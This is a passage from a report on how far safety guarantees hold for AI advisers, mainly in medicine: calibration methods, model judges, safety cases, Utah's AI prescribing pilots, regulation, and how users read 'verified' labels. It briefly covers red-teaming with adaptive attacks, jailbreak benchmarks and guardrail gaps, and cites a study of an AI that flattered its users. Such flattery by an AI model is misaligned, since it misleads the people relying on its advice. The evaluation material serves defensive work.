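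Rahman and colleagues' remedy is a separate cut-off for each kind of field. With a 1% error limit for destinations, between 0% and 0.3% were wrong across six language models. But with these cut-offs, the agents' usefulness score was only 9.4% to 14.9%. Each group of fields also needs its own calibration cases, at least 99 for a 1% limit. Fields containing passwords and other credentials had between 0 and 22, so the researchers had to pool them with other high-risk fields. A hospital would face the same shortage for rare diseases, and however much data it had, a group's error rate would not be a guarantee for any one patient.

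### Harder and hostile questions

A guarantee from calibration data also depends on users continuing to ask the same mix of questions. Suppose a system gives unsafe advice on 0.5% of routine questions and 5.5% of hard ones. If one calibration question in ten is hard, the overall rate is 1%. If doctors later use the system mainly when they are stuck, so that half their questions are hard, the rate rises to 3% even though the software has not changed.

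If the maker knows the new mix, Angelopoulos and colleagues show how to reweight the calibration cases. In this example, each hard case would count five times and each routine case about 0.56 times. The correction works only if the failure rate within each type of question stays the same. Their general bound for unknown changes is very loose. With 999 calibration cases, if the distribution shifts by 0.1% from each case to the next, the bound rises from 1% to about 101%.

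Hostile users are harder to allow for, because they search for questions that the system handles badly. Angelopoulos and colleagues suggest giving each calibration case its worst loss under a defined set of alterations. This protects only against those alterations. Kaur makes the general point that a clean test record puts no upper limit on failures in use unless something links the test questions to the ones users ask. All the failures could come from questions that testers almost never ask.

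Makers can hire experts to attack the system. An expert who tries a hundred prompts, adapting each to the last response, has run only one trial, but that trial can be very informative. In Kaur's illustration, an attack breaks 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of acceptable ones, so a failed attack multiplies the odds that the system is acceptable by nine. A fixed list of prompts would need about 4,400 clean results to provide equally strong evidence that the failure rate is 1 in 2,000 rather than 1 in 1,000. If the attack breaks 90% of both kinds of system, its failure is no evidence that the system is acceptable. To learn whether a failed attack is evidence, testers have to try the attack on a model that they know has the flaw, and Kaur found that laboratories almost never report doing this.

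### When language models can earn a certificate

Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, starts from a simple piece of arithmetic. Suppose a model answers 240 of 1,000 questions wrongly, and the limit is 10% of the answers shown. Even a perfect filter that withheld only wrong answers would have to withhold 156 of them, leaving 84 wrong among 844. In general, if the error rate *e* is above the limit *a*, the system must withhold at least this share of its answers:

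(*e* − *a*)/(1 − *a*)

No better method or larger calibration set can get below this minimum. The table gives it for a 10% limit on five of the eight datasets, averaged over five models.

| Task | Error rate | Minimum share withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Extracting data into a fixed format | 3.3% | 0% |
| Humanities exam questions | 33.3% | 25.9% |
| Finding names in news text (CoNLL) | 35.6% | 28.4% |
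| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 44.1% | 37.9% |
| Open factual questions (NQ Open) | 80.4% | 78.2% |

Real filters do worse, because their scores only partly separate right answers from wrong ones. The best general score was how often ten further samples matched the model's answer.

Kotte tested 716 combinations of model, dataset, score and error limit, using six open-weight models with 3 to 72 billion parameters and limits from 5% to 20%. The study used a variant of conformal risk control that guarantees, with 90% confidence, that the error rate among the answers shown is within the limit. This guarantee avoids two weaknesses of the basic method but is harder to achieve. Three ways of calculating the bound certified 51, 72 and 80 combinations, so the best certified only 11.2%. It certified 8 of the 628 combinations in which errors varied most from case to case.

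None of the certificates issued in the main run failed on the test data, and one of the best method's 409 certificates failed across five random splits. For the 51 combinations that all three methods certified, the system withheld 6.2% to 7.6% of answers on average. For all 80 that the best method certified, it withheld 11.5%. These modest figures come from the easy cases, since most of the hard ones were not certified.

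Kotte then calibrated the systems on one dataset and used them on another. The error rate exceeded the 10% limit in 14 of 16 transfers. A version that adjusts its cut-off as results come in also failed in 14. A monitor that received the correct answer to every question, including those the system had declined to answer, exceeded the limit in none. Kotte also proves that if the monitor receives feedback only on answers the system showed, no method can guarantee the limit under arbitrary changes in the data unless it never answers. For medical advice, experts would therefore have to keep reviewing the recommendations the system withheld.

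These experiments measured wrong answers, not harmful advice, and used models from 2024 and 2025. Newer models make fewer mistakes, so they will have to withhold fewer answers. But the formula still applies to them, and safety limits are usually far stricter than 10%.

*C-SafeGen* (Kang, Chen and Li, 2026) describes a way to certify language models without withholding answers. A second model, called a guardrail, checks the text one claim at a time as the first model writes it. If a claim looks unsafe, the software has the first model rewrite it. If the rewrites keep looking unsafe, the software randomly changes the first model's internal state to help it find something safer. A calibration test gives an upper limit on the average risk, and a related test identifies which settings keep that risk below a chosen level.

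They tested Llama-3.1 models on two sets of harmful requests, AdvBench and JailbreakBench, with added text designed to defeat the models' safeguards. Every setting they evaluated stayed below the 10% limit they had set. An answer took about 7 seconds, or under 5 with a faster version, while generating ten answers and picking the safest took over 40. Because the software rewrites answers, there is no share of withheld answers to compare with Kotte's. A 10% limit would be far too high for prescriptions, although the test requests were much more hostile than a doctor's would be.

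### When the judge is a model

In C-SafeGen, "risk" means the guardrail's estimate of the probability that an answer is unsafe. The same guardrail directs the rewriting and supplies the score, so if it misses a dangerous dose, the dose will stay in the answer and the certificate will count it as safe. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that the certificate depends heavily on the guardrail's quality and coverage, and that new kinds of attack may invalidate it.

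Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, offer a correction for imperfect judges. People label a small set of answers, and the maker uses it to estimate two rates: how often the judge flags unsafe answers (the hit rate) and how often it flags safe ones (the false-alarm rate). The limit on flagged answers is then:

false-alarm rate + (hit rate − false-alarm rate) × limit on unsafe answers

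Suppose the judge flags 80% of unsafe answers and 5% of safe ones, and the limit on unsafe answers is 1%. The judge would flag 5.75% of answers from a system exactly at the limit and 5% from a flawless one, a difference of 0.75 percentage points. An estimate of the false-alarm rate from 100 human-labelled safe answers has a standard error of about 2.2 points, which alone is too large for the test to distinguish the two systems.

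Feng and colleagues make the test stricter to allow for this uncertainty. By their formula, the maker would need about 2,200 human-labelled safe answers for a flawless system to have a 50% chance of passing, however many answers the judge checked. Without the judge, 299 human-labelled cases with no failures would be enough. A model judge can save a lot of human work when it is very accurate or the limit is loose. Feng and colleagues' simulations used a limit of 25%, and they warn that their approximations may be imprecise for rare failures, which matter most in a safety guarantee.

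Another option is to let the judge decline to answer. Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, accept the judge's verdict only if its confidence is above a calibrated cut-off. Otherwise the judge searches the web and tries again with a second cut-off. This kept the error rate among accepted verdicts at the target on factual questions, where the researchers had correct answers for calibration. Calibrating a judge on safety requires reference verdicts from people, who often disagree. Two hospitals with different views on the blood pressure thresholds for sepsis could calibrate the same judge on the same cases and certify different failure rates.

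## Safety cases, regulators and staged release

A doctor who uses a dosing tool can't recheck its proof or its calibration cases, so someone else has to check the guarantee. The maker does this first, but it wants to sell the product. For aircraft and many medical devices, a government agency or an outside assessor also examines the maker's evidence. A proof or a test result covers only part of the product, so the reviewer needs more than that. Makers in these fields often write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

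### Claim, argument and evidence

Suppose the maker of a dosing tool claims that the tool never recommends more than 250 millilitres of fluid an hour for a patient with heart failure. The maker's evidence is a proof that the software respects this limit whenever the patient's record lists heart failure. The proof establishes the claim only if every patient with heart failure has it listed in the record. Once the maker writes that assumption down, a reviewer can ask for evidence of it.

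The evidence may not exist, because doctors sometimes mention a diagnosis only in their notes. The maker could add a machine learning component that reads the notes and flags heart failure. It is almost impossible to prove that such a component is always right, so the safety case has to rest on how the maker trained and tested it.

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out a method for this from the University of York. It combines a development process with reusable patterns for the argument. The table applies the method's six stages to the invented component.

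| Stage | What the maker has to establish | Heart failure example |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | The component's role in the system and the hazards it could contribute to | If it misses a patient with heart failure, the ceiling won't apply to her |
| Safety requirements | Measurable targets that make it safe enough for that role | It misses at most 1 in 100 patients with heart failure, even in notes full of abbreviations |
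| Data management | Data that suit those targets | Notes from similar wards, including hurried ones from night admissions, with labels from heart specialists |
| Model learning | A model that meets the targets in the developers' own tests | The developers accept more false alarms in exchange for fewer misses |
| Model verification | The same result on data that the developers haven't used | It misses none of 299 new patients with heart failure |
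| Model deployment | Safe behaviour inside the complete system | If a patient's notes fail to load, the tool applies the ceiling anyway |

*Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023) explains that the safety requirements in AMLAS always concern performance and robustness. In the example, the miss rate concerns performance and the abbreviations concern robustness. AMLAS covers models that learn from labelled examples before release. It would suit the note reader, but it would need changes for the AI Clinician, which was trained by reinforcement learning, or for a tool that keeps learning in use.

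*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies AMLAS to the part of a car's emergency braking system that recognises pedestrians. Even for this narrow component, the process calls for 34 separate pieces of evidence. The paper also stresses that the safety argument for a component belongs inside a larger one for the whole system. For a dosing tool, that larger argument has to include what the doctor does with the advice.

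A product's maker usually writes its safety case and may not look hard for reasons to doubt the product. A good reviewer therefore checks the steps on the page and also looks for missing ones, such as the assumption about the record. Following AMLAS doesn't provide that review. It is guidance, not certification, and Hawkins and colleagues' document disclaims responsibility for any loss from using it.

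### A staged release in Utah

Utah is trying a more gradual approach, in which doctors check every decision at first and fewer later. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can work with the relevant regulator to relax a state rule for one company for up to a year at a time. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* reports that on 5 October 2026 Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in which an AI system issues new prescriptions for mild to moderate acne.

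A patient answers a questionnaire and scans their face from five angles. The system then chooses from a short list of topical treatments, such as tretinoin, clindamycin and azelaic acid. It can't order oral medicine, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. It also blocks patients or passes them to a person if they are under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or have severe acne or a known reason to avoid the drugs.

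These restrictions work like a shield, so they too depend on correct information. A patient who doesn't know she is pregnant will answer "no" on the questionnaire and may still get a prescription.

ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) gives the company's account of how the checks decrease:

1. For the first 100 patients, two physicians independently approve each prescription before the patient receives it. This stage lasts at least four weeks.
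2. For up to 500 patients, the system issues prescriptions directly, and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly. This stage lasts at least eight weeks.
3. After that, a physician reviews a 10% sample each month, along with every case that involves a side effect or that the system has passed to a person.

Published accounts differ on the details. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) mentions one physician in the first stage, daily reviews in the second and weekly samples in the third. The state's description matches the company's on all three points.

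To move to the next stage, the company needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. The state also requires that the system has never missed a case it should have blocked.

### What a few hundred patients can show

By the rule of three, if no failures occurred in 100 patients, the true failure rate could still plausibly be as high as about 3%. With 500 patients, it could be as high as about 0.6%. These figures are illustrative and do not come from the pilot.

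The target for agreement is weaker evidence, because a system that disagreed with physicians in 5 of 100 cases would pass even though its long-run disagreement rate could be as high as 10%. Legion Health's pilot, which renews psychiatric prescriptions, has stricter targets. The company must exceed 98% agreement over 250 requests, then reach 99% over the next 1,000, according to TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot*.

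Agreement between a physician and the system is an imperfect measure of safety. Two dermatologists may choose different creams for the same face without either being wrong, and a physician and the system can both overlook the same problem. In its *Regulatory Relief Process*, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy partly addresses this by expecting companies to publish how often human reviewers disagree with the AI and with each other. Nolla's use of two independent physicians in the first stage should make that comparison possible. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI* reports that clinicians agreed with Doctronic, an AI that renews existing prescriptions, about as often as with one another, and that most disagreements involved mild risks.

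During the first stage, two physicians can stop a bad prescription before it reaches a patient, so the number of adverse events among the 100 patients, even if it is zero, reflects the system and the physicians working together. The system works without them in the second stage, so the prescriptions they rejected in the first stage are better evidence of what will happen next.

Utah has already tightened its rule on when Doctronic can move past full physician review. The original rule required 250 prescriptions in total, so a good record on common drugs could have qualified rarer ones with hardly any cases. Now each group of medicines needs 250 prescriptions of its own. This is the same remedy as setting a separate cut-off for each group in a statistical guarantee, and it has the same drawback, because rarer drugs take much longer to qualify.

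The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) doubted that the Doctronic pilot was safe at all. In an April 2026 letter signed by 11 of its 14 members, it argued that every refill requires a fresh clinical assessment and that, without one, patients could stay on outdated treatment for months or years. A refill can be on the approved list, at the right dose and free of known interactions, and still involve an error of omission because nobody asked whether the patient should stop taking the drug.

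The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) describes the pilot as a controlled test in which a physician reviewed every refill during the first phase. That doesn't address the board's worry about later phases. The limit on how many refills a patient can get before seeing a clinician is a better answer, and it works like a duty with a deadline. The board has since set up a working group that discusses new proposals with the state.

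If a severe adverse event occurs in a pilot, the company must report it within 24 hours, and physicians then go back to reviewing every prescription. Throughout the pilot, each prescription carries a licensed physician's name, and the company can't use its terms of service to escape liability for medical harm. The state says explicitly that an agreement is not an endorsement, and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and Nolla* (2026) forbids Nolla from implying one in its advertising.

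### What the law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, addresses over-reliance on systems that the Act classes as high-risk. The maker must supply such a system in a way that lets the people overseeing it understand what it can and can't do, and remain aware of "automation bias", the tendency to rely too much on a system's output.

This duty has not started yet. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* changed the timetable. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by their own safety laws. National Law Review lists medical devices among those products, so the later date will apply to most high-risk dosing tools.

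According to Modulos, a company that sells compliance software, high-risk systems already on the market before these dates stay exempt until their design changes significantly, although public authorities must make theirs comply by August 2030. This gives the maker of an old system a reason to put off a major redesign, even one that would make it safer.

The duty is also narrow, since someone can know about automation bias and still follow bad advice at the end of a night shift. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that the Act neglects the design and working conditions that cause over-reliance because it concentrates on the maker. They question whether the Act should require only awareness when it could regulate the risk itself.

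In the United States, much depends on whether software is a medical device, because the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates devices. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, decision-support software is not a device if it meets four conditions:

- It doesn't analyse medical images or signals from diagnostic equipment.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as patient records and guidelines.
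- It gives its recommendations to a health professional.
- It lets that professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that she doesn't rely mainly on the software.

The last condition, that doctors can review the basis for a recommendation, fits badly with a safety guarantee. A maker who tells doctors that they needn't check for overdoses is inviting them to rely on the software to catch them, and doctors can't review a proof they can't read. A tool sold on the strength of its guarantee may therefore be a medical device. The FDA would then be responsible for examining the proof, which seems sensible since doctors can't.

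Nolla's system analyses photographs of faces and, after the first 100 patients, prescribes before any professional has seen the case, so it seems unlikely to meet all four conditions. Utah can waive only its own rules, not federal ones. Sara Gerke, a law professor who spoke to ASCO AI in Oncology, asked whether the system is a device and, if so, whether the FDA permitted it before the pilot began.

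### How a guarantee lapses

A guarantee applies to one version of the software, one specification and one set of assumptions. If any of these changes, the guarantee may no longer hold, even though the screen looks the same.

When a maker retrains a model, the earlier test results still apply to the old version. If a tool advises 100 patients a day, ruling out a failure rate above 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 cases without a failure, or a month of use. A maker who updates the model every two weeks will never collect enough. Rerunning a stored set of test cases is quicker, but the evidence gets weaker with each version the maker tries on the same set.

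A shield's ban still applies after any change to the model behind it, provided the shield and the data it reads stay the same. That data can change without anyone changing the AI. For example, the AI Clinician's vasopressor limit is set per kilogram of body weight. If a hospital began entering weights in pounds, a shield based on that limit would allow more than twice the intended dose.

A guarantee can also stop holding when the patients change. Nolla's chief medical advisor told KSL that he hopes the company can eventually treat patients from the age of 13, but a clean record in adults would be weak evidence of safety in younger patients. The patients may also change without the company deciding to accept a new group, for instance if people start using the app for rashes that only look like acne.

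A new medical guideline can make the specification out of date even if the software and the patients haven't changed. If doctors agreed to lower the fluid ceiling for heart failure to 200 millilitres an hour, a tool proven never to exceed 250 could still recommend 220. The proof would still be correct, and a monitor using the old ceiling would detect no violations.

The simplest kind of monitoring compares today's patients with those in the tests, by age, diagnosis and how much of the record is missing. It needs no expert opinion, so it can raise an alarm within days, but it can't show whether the advice has become unsafe. Physicians can judge that by reviewing recommendations, if they review enough of them. Suppose a system writes 1,000 prescriptions a month and a physician reviews a random 10%. If an update makes 1 in 100 prescriptions unsafe, the first month's sample has about a 63% chance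 of including one. By the end of that month, about ten patients will have received an unsafe prescription. If the update makes 1 in 1,000 unsafe, the chance of the sample including one is under 10% a month and about 45% over six months.

Reports of side effects can reveal some cases the sample misses, but a patient whose cream stings may stop using it and tell nobody. Reviewers may also notice an outdated specification, because they will disagree with the system more often once they follow the new guideline, but somebody then has to work out that the specification is at fault and not the reviewers.

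Utah's agreements limit some of these risks by contract. Nolla may do only what its approved proposal describes, and any amendment needs the signatures of all the parties. Whether a routine retraining counts as an amendment depends on how specifically the proposal describes the model. The permission also ends after 12 months unless the state renews it, which is a cruder safeguard but doesn't depend on anyone noticing a change.

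## Telling users about the guarantee

A doctor usually learns of the guarantee from a phrase on a screen or a seal on a login page, though a reviewer may read the whole safety case. Computer scientists have hoped that proofs would persuade users as well as reviewers. *Trustworthy AI* (2020), for example, presents formal verification as one way to build users' trust in a system.

### A robo-adviser with a proof

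Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025) tested this hope directly in *Formal verification for robo-advisors*. They asked 520 people in Germany to imagine that they had inherited €100,000 and could hand any part of it to an adviser at an online bank. One group read about a robo-adviser called FinBot, with no mention of quality checks. A second group read that TÜV, a well-known German inspection body, had certified FinBot, and a third read that FinBot was mathematically verified and formally proven to work correctly. The fourth group had a human adviser.

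The proof did not raise trust. On a five-point scale, average trust was 3.16 for the plain FinBot, 3.06 for the certified one and 3.04 for the verified one. Ratings of mistrust and dependability hardly differed either.

People did entrust slightly more money to the verified FinBot, an average of €56,020 compared with €54,454 for the certified version and €51,673 for the plain one. The median was €65,000 for the verified version and €50,000 for the other two. Tausch and colleagues see a hint that proof affects behaviour without affecting reported trust, but the evidence is weak because the differences were not statistically significant. Individual amounts varied so much that the true average for the verified version could plausibly be anywhere from about €3,000 below the plain version's to €12,000 above it.

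The proof made people feel they understood the adviser better (3.30 versus 2.95 out of 5). The researchers did not test whether that understanding was correct. A client who wrongly feels well informed may not look for the limits of the proof.

News about results had a much larger effect. Participants next read that their investment had either gained 10% a year or lost 3% a year over five years, partly because of the market. Those who read about a gain rated the adviser's dependability at 4.91 out of 7, compared with 3.42 among those who read about a loss. Tausch and colleagues had expected the verified adviser to lose the most trust after a loss, but found no clear sign of this.

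No real money was at stake in this experiment. FinBot made the investments itself, so participants had no bad advice to catch, and the amounts measure willingness to delegate rather than decisions about single recommendations. No published experiment seems to have tested whether people who are told that one kind of unsafe advice is impossible become worse at catching other kinds. The evidence on that is indirect, from studies of labels, disclosed accuracy and confidence scores.

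### Seals and certificates

An earlier study, *In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024), also found that seals on AI systems generally did not change trust, although trust rose among people who trusted the organisation behind the seal. Participants most wanted verification, even though they understood the seals for it less well than any others they saw.

Other surveys are more favourable to labels. Scharowski et al. (2023), in *Certification labels for trustworthy AI*, interviewed 12 people and surveyed 302. Labels significantly raised people's stated trust and their willingness to use AI, especially when the stakes were high. The issuer may explain some of the disagreement. Kahdan, Stead and Salge (2024), in *How to Certify AI*, found that the certifying organisation affected perceived trustworthiness more than any other feature of a certificate, and that self-certification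 had a negligible effect. But the issuer can't explain all of the disagreement, because TÜV's name didn't help FinBot. *How to Certify AI* also found that, for high-risk uses, people trusted a certificate for the application more than one for the process that produced it.

People also readily say that a guarantee would make them more willing to use software. In *Are Users More Willing to Use Formally Verified Password Managers?*, Carreira, Ferreira and Mendes (2025) asked 200 people what would make them more willing to use software that stores their passwords. Of these, 86.5% said being "mathematically correct" would, about the same share as for being easy for beginners, and 76.5% said the same of certification by the "Password Manager Security Group", a name the researchers had invented for a group that did not exist.

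Fewer studies measure behaviour. OwnYourAI's *Certified But Imperfect*, a consultancy's summary of an academic study, describes 644 people who used an AI system to identify bacterial infestations. Before using it, they trusted a certified version more than an uncertified one (3.53 against 3.19) and reported being slightly less vigilant (3.67 against 3.87). Afterwards, the system's reliability affected both ratings more than the certificate did. When the system was unreliable, the certificate reduced under-reliance by helping people follow the system's correct advice more often. It also raised their expectations, and they lost trust when the system fell short.

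### Telling people how often the adviser is right

A maker can publish a number instead of a seal. Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues (2024) tested this in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, using transcripts from a 1950s American game show in which three contestants all claimed to be the same person and two were lying. Each of the 545 participants read five transcripts and guessed who was telling the truth. They then saw an AI system's guess for each transcript and could keep their own answer or switch. Participants earned $3 if one of their final answers, chosen at random, was correct.

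The researchers chose the transcripts so that the AI was right about 20%, 40% or 60% of them. Random guesses would be right 33% of the time. Half the participants learned the AI's accuracy before they decided whether to switch, and the others learned only that an AI had made guesses.

When people weren't told that their adviser was 20% accurate, they switched to its answers often enough to end up significantly less accurate than they had been alone. Disclosing its accuracy prevented that loss. With the 60% accurate adviser, people improved by about as much whether or not they knew its accuracy. With the 40% accurate adviser, people did not improve, even when they knew its accuracy.

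This experiment measured reliance, since participants made real choices for money. The sets of transcripts differed in difficulty, and people did worse than chance on the 20% set before they saw any advice, so comparisons between the three advisers are unreliable. The comparison between people who knew the adviser's accuracy and people who didn't is more reliable, because both groups read the same transcripts.

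Bhattacharya and colleagues also asked people how many of the AI's guesses they thought were right. They conclude that people relied too much on the weak advisers because they overestimated how good those advisers would be. A maker who publishes only a guarantee leaves users to estimate in the same way how good the system is at everything the guarantee doesn't cover.

The disclosed figure applied to the five cases in front of the participants. Doctors lack this advantage because a hospital can report only an average over past patients.

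### Confidence in each recommendation

A system can also display its confidence in each recommendation. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (2026), Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles with five possible answers each. People first answered alone, then saw a simulated AI's advice, marked as high, medium or low confidence, and could change their answer. The advice was right for ten of the puzzles. In a pilot, people working alone solved about 26% of the puzzles.

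The confidence was well calibrated on eight puzzles, meaning it was high when the advice was right and low when it was wrong. It was the reverse on seven puzzles and medium on the other five. Seeing the advice raised accuracy by 20 percentage points on the well-calibrated puzzles and by 2 points on the badly calibrated ones.

Bad calibration increased both over-reliance and under-reliance. Fregosi and colleagues' index of over-reliance compares how often people who started with the right answer accepted wrong advice with how often they rejected it. This index rose from 0.14 to 0.46. A matching index of under-reliance, for people who started with a wrong answer, rose from 0.54 to 6.29. A value above 1 means that people rejected correct advice more often than they accepted it.

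The results are roughly what you would expect if people simply followed the label. Everyone saw the same puzzles in the same order, so some of the gap may also come from which puzzles had misleading labels. But reliance clearly changed with the displayed confidence, even when it was misplaced.

A badge that reads "verified safe" beside every recommendation would probably act like a high-confidence label. But because the badge never changes, a doctor couldn't use it to spot the recommendations most likely to be wrong.

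### A narrow promise heard as a broad one

In interviews before their survey, Carreira and colleagues showed ten people a password manager with a green icon beside each feature that developers could formally verify. When asked what was verified, six people named the password generator and the storage, and one didn't know. The other three thought the whole product was verified, and one of them explained, "I saw the icon in several places." That mistake is easy to understand, but ten people are too few to estimate how common it is.

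Some survey respondents also expected more than they were promised. The survey described the software's features as "as trustworthy as a mathematical proof", and one respondent expected to be harder to hack. But a proof that a generator produces unpredictable passwords doesn't protect a user who types one into a fake website.

Tausch and colleagues cite a similar case from the early days of online shopping. Accountants offered shops a seal called WebTrust to assure customers about the shops' business and security practices. Houston and Taylor found in 1999 that the seal instead raised customers' expectations of product quality.

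In *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"* (Dorsch and Deroy, 2024), 478 people read guidelines for either "trustworthy" or "reliable" AI in cars. Those who read the "trustworthy" version rated the technology as more benevolent and easier to use, but the two groups' judgements of specific driving scenarios did not differ significantly.

Tausch and colleagues explain that a proof could show that FinBot always gives a cautious client a low-risk portfolio. The introduction that participants read described FinBot more broadly, with a promise of "correct functioning". A client might take that to mean that FinBot picks good investments, although a low-risk portfolio can still lose money.

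People can learn what a proof covers if they have a reason to look. *LeanSide* (2026) describes software that translates students' mathematical arguments into a formal language, checks them, and restates each step in ordinary words. When students doubted an argument, a "verified" mark on the whole argument did not immediately make them more confident. Their confidence rose once they had checked that each verified step was what they had meant. These students were examining their own work and had time to do it, whereas a doctor has less time and did not write the specification. Even trained people often misread specifications.

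### How a true guarantee can increase harm

Suppose an advisory system gives dangerous advice in 10 of every 100 cases. In two of those cases it recommends something the specification bans, and in the other eight it makes some other dangerous error. Users catch 80% of these recommendations, so they miss two, which cause harm.

The maker now adds a shield that blocks the two banned recommendations, and tells users about the guarantee. The number of harms depends on how carefully users check the remaining advice.

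| Share of the other eight errors that users catch | Harms per 100 cases |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.8 |
| 80%, as before | 1.6 |
| 75% | 2.0, the same as without the guarantee |
| 70% | 2.4 |
| 50% | 4.0 |

If users catch fewer than 75% of the remaining errors, the guarantee leaves patients worse off, even though it is true and the shield works perfectly.

The drop in the catch rate that would cancel out the benefit is:

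(banned errors / other dangerous errors) × share of errors that users missed before

Here that is 2/8 × 20%, or 5 percentage points. If users had been catching 95% of errors, it would be only 1.25 points. Complacency is therefore most dangerous where users were already careful and the guarantee covers few of the possible errors. Coverage may well be this low in practice, since most severe errors in the NOHARM benchmark were omissions, which a ban doesn't prevent.

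The formula assumes that users catch both kinds of error equally often. Makers are likely to ban the best-known dangers first, and users may already catch most of those. If users caught 95% of the banned recommendations and about 76% of the other errors, two harms would still get through without the shield, but the shield would prevent only 0.1 of them. If users then caught 75% of the other errors instead of about 76%, the benefit would be cancelled out.

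The guarantee can still reduce total harm if the errors it prevents are severe enough. Suppose users catch 80% of both kinds of error without the guarantee, and each banned recommendation does five times as much harm as any other error. The break-even catch rate for the remaining errors then falls from 75% to 55%. A guarantee against rare but fatal overdoses could therefore be worthwhile even if it made users much more complacent about milder mistakes.

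### Where the freed attention goes

Telling users about the guarantee may not make them complacent. A doctor who no longer has to compare the fluid rate with the maximum for heart failure can spend that time checking the patient's kidneys. If this let doctors catch 90% of the remaining errors, harms would fall to 0.8 per 100 cases, less than half the original number.

This is a good argument for guarantees, but the doctor has to know which check she can drop. She can't learn that from the words "verified safe", so she may check everything as before and save no time, or she may check everything less. OwnYourAI describes lower vigilance, which fits the second possibility, but the difference was small and based on what people reported before they had used the system.

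An experiment could settle the question by giving doctors realistic cases with planted errors and assigning them at random to four groups:

- the original system, with all ten dangerous recommendations and no statement about safety
- the shielded system, with no statement
- the shielded system, labelled "verified safe"
- the shielded system, with a statement of exactly what the shield blocks

The main result would be the share of the eight uncovered errors that each group caught. If doctors with the exact statement caught more than doctors with the same system but no statement, they would have shifted their freed attention to the remaining risks. If doctors who saw "verified safe" caught fewer, the label would be making them less careful. The researchers should also count how often each group rejected good advice, because fewer needless rejections would be a benefit of the guarantee that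 the table leaves out. Eye tracking could show which parts of a case doctors stopped checking.

The experiment would need about 1,100 planted errors in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the catch rate from 80% to 75%. At eight errors per doctor, that is nearly 140 doctors per group, and more in practice because decisions by the same doctor tend to be similar. The experiment should also run for weeks, because months of good advice may reduce a doctor's vigilance more than any label would.

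### What a usable statement needs

*Formal Verification for Human-Centred Trust in AI* (Salehi Fathabadi, 2026) warns of "certification theatre", where a system meets formal requirements but does not address people's concerns about understanding, control and accountability. The paper proposes telling people what was proved, under what assumptions and with what confidence. It is a position paper with no experimental evidence, but its list is a good start.

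For the invented dosing tool, a fuller statement could look like this.

| Part | Possible wording | What a doctor might assume from "verified safe" |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Never recommends more than 250 ml of fluid an hour in heart failure | Every dose is safe |
| Assumption | Applies only if the patient's record lists heart failure | The tool can recognise heart failure |
| Exclusions | Does not check for kidney failure | Somebody has covered all the usual dangers |
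| Failure rate | Specialists judged 40 of 2,000 test recommendations unsafe for other reasons | The failure rate is zero |
| Source | An outside laboratory checked version 4.2 in March | The check is independent and up to date |
| Action | Check kidney function before prescribing | No further check is necessary |

Disclosing the failure rate has the best experimental support, because Bhattacharya and colleagues showed that a plain accuracy figure can stop people from following a poor adviser. The rate should be stated separately from the guarantee, because a combined figure would hide that the tool's failure rate is zero for the ceiling, provided the record is right, and 2% for everything else in the test.

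A list of what the guarantee doesn't cover seems less likely to help. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports an experiment with 2,610 people and an AI system that tended to flatter its users. Some participants saw a warning about the flattery, and others saw one that also described its effects. Both warnings slightly lowered trust in the system but did little to reduce the influence of its advice. An instruction such as "check kidney function" may work better than a general warning because it gives the doctor something to do, but nobody seems to have compared the two for a system with a safety guarantee.

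The full statement is also too long to read at every prescription. It could go in the training material, while the screen shows only the part that matters for the current patient instead of a permanent badge. For someone whose record lists heart failure and kidney disease, the message might read, "Fluid ceiling applied. Kidney function not considered."

The maker can test the wording before release by asking doctors whether the tool would block a dose that is dangerous only because the patient's kidneys have failed. The correct answer is no, so if many doctors answer yes, the maker should rewrite the statement, even if it is true.

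## When people do not follow verified advice

A user can understand a guarantee perfectly and still ignore the advice. The ACAS X theorem holds only if pilots respond within five seconds, accelerate at 0.25 g or more, and keep following the advice. Radar records show how often real pilots do this.

### A year of collision warnings over Europe

*The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022) is a study for Eurocontrol, the agency that coordinates air traffic control in Europe. It uses twelve months of radar records from the busiest part of European airspace. The pilots were using TCAS II, the older system, so the results are only indirect evidence about ACAS X.

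The study covers 1,176 first advisories that lasted at least eight seconds. (FlightGlobal gives 1,184, from an edition that the researchers later corrected.) The researchers could not score 144 of the advisories because the radar messages did not include the vertical speed limit. After eight seconds, pilots were following 38% of the remaining advisories correctly. In 24% of cases their response was too weak or absent, in 34% the aircraft was moving in the opposite direction, and in 5% they overdid the manoeuvre.

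| Advice | Number scored at 8 s | Followed at 8 s | Opposite at 8 s | Followed at 12 s | Followed at 16 s | Followed at 8 s, lenient scoring |
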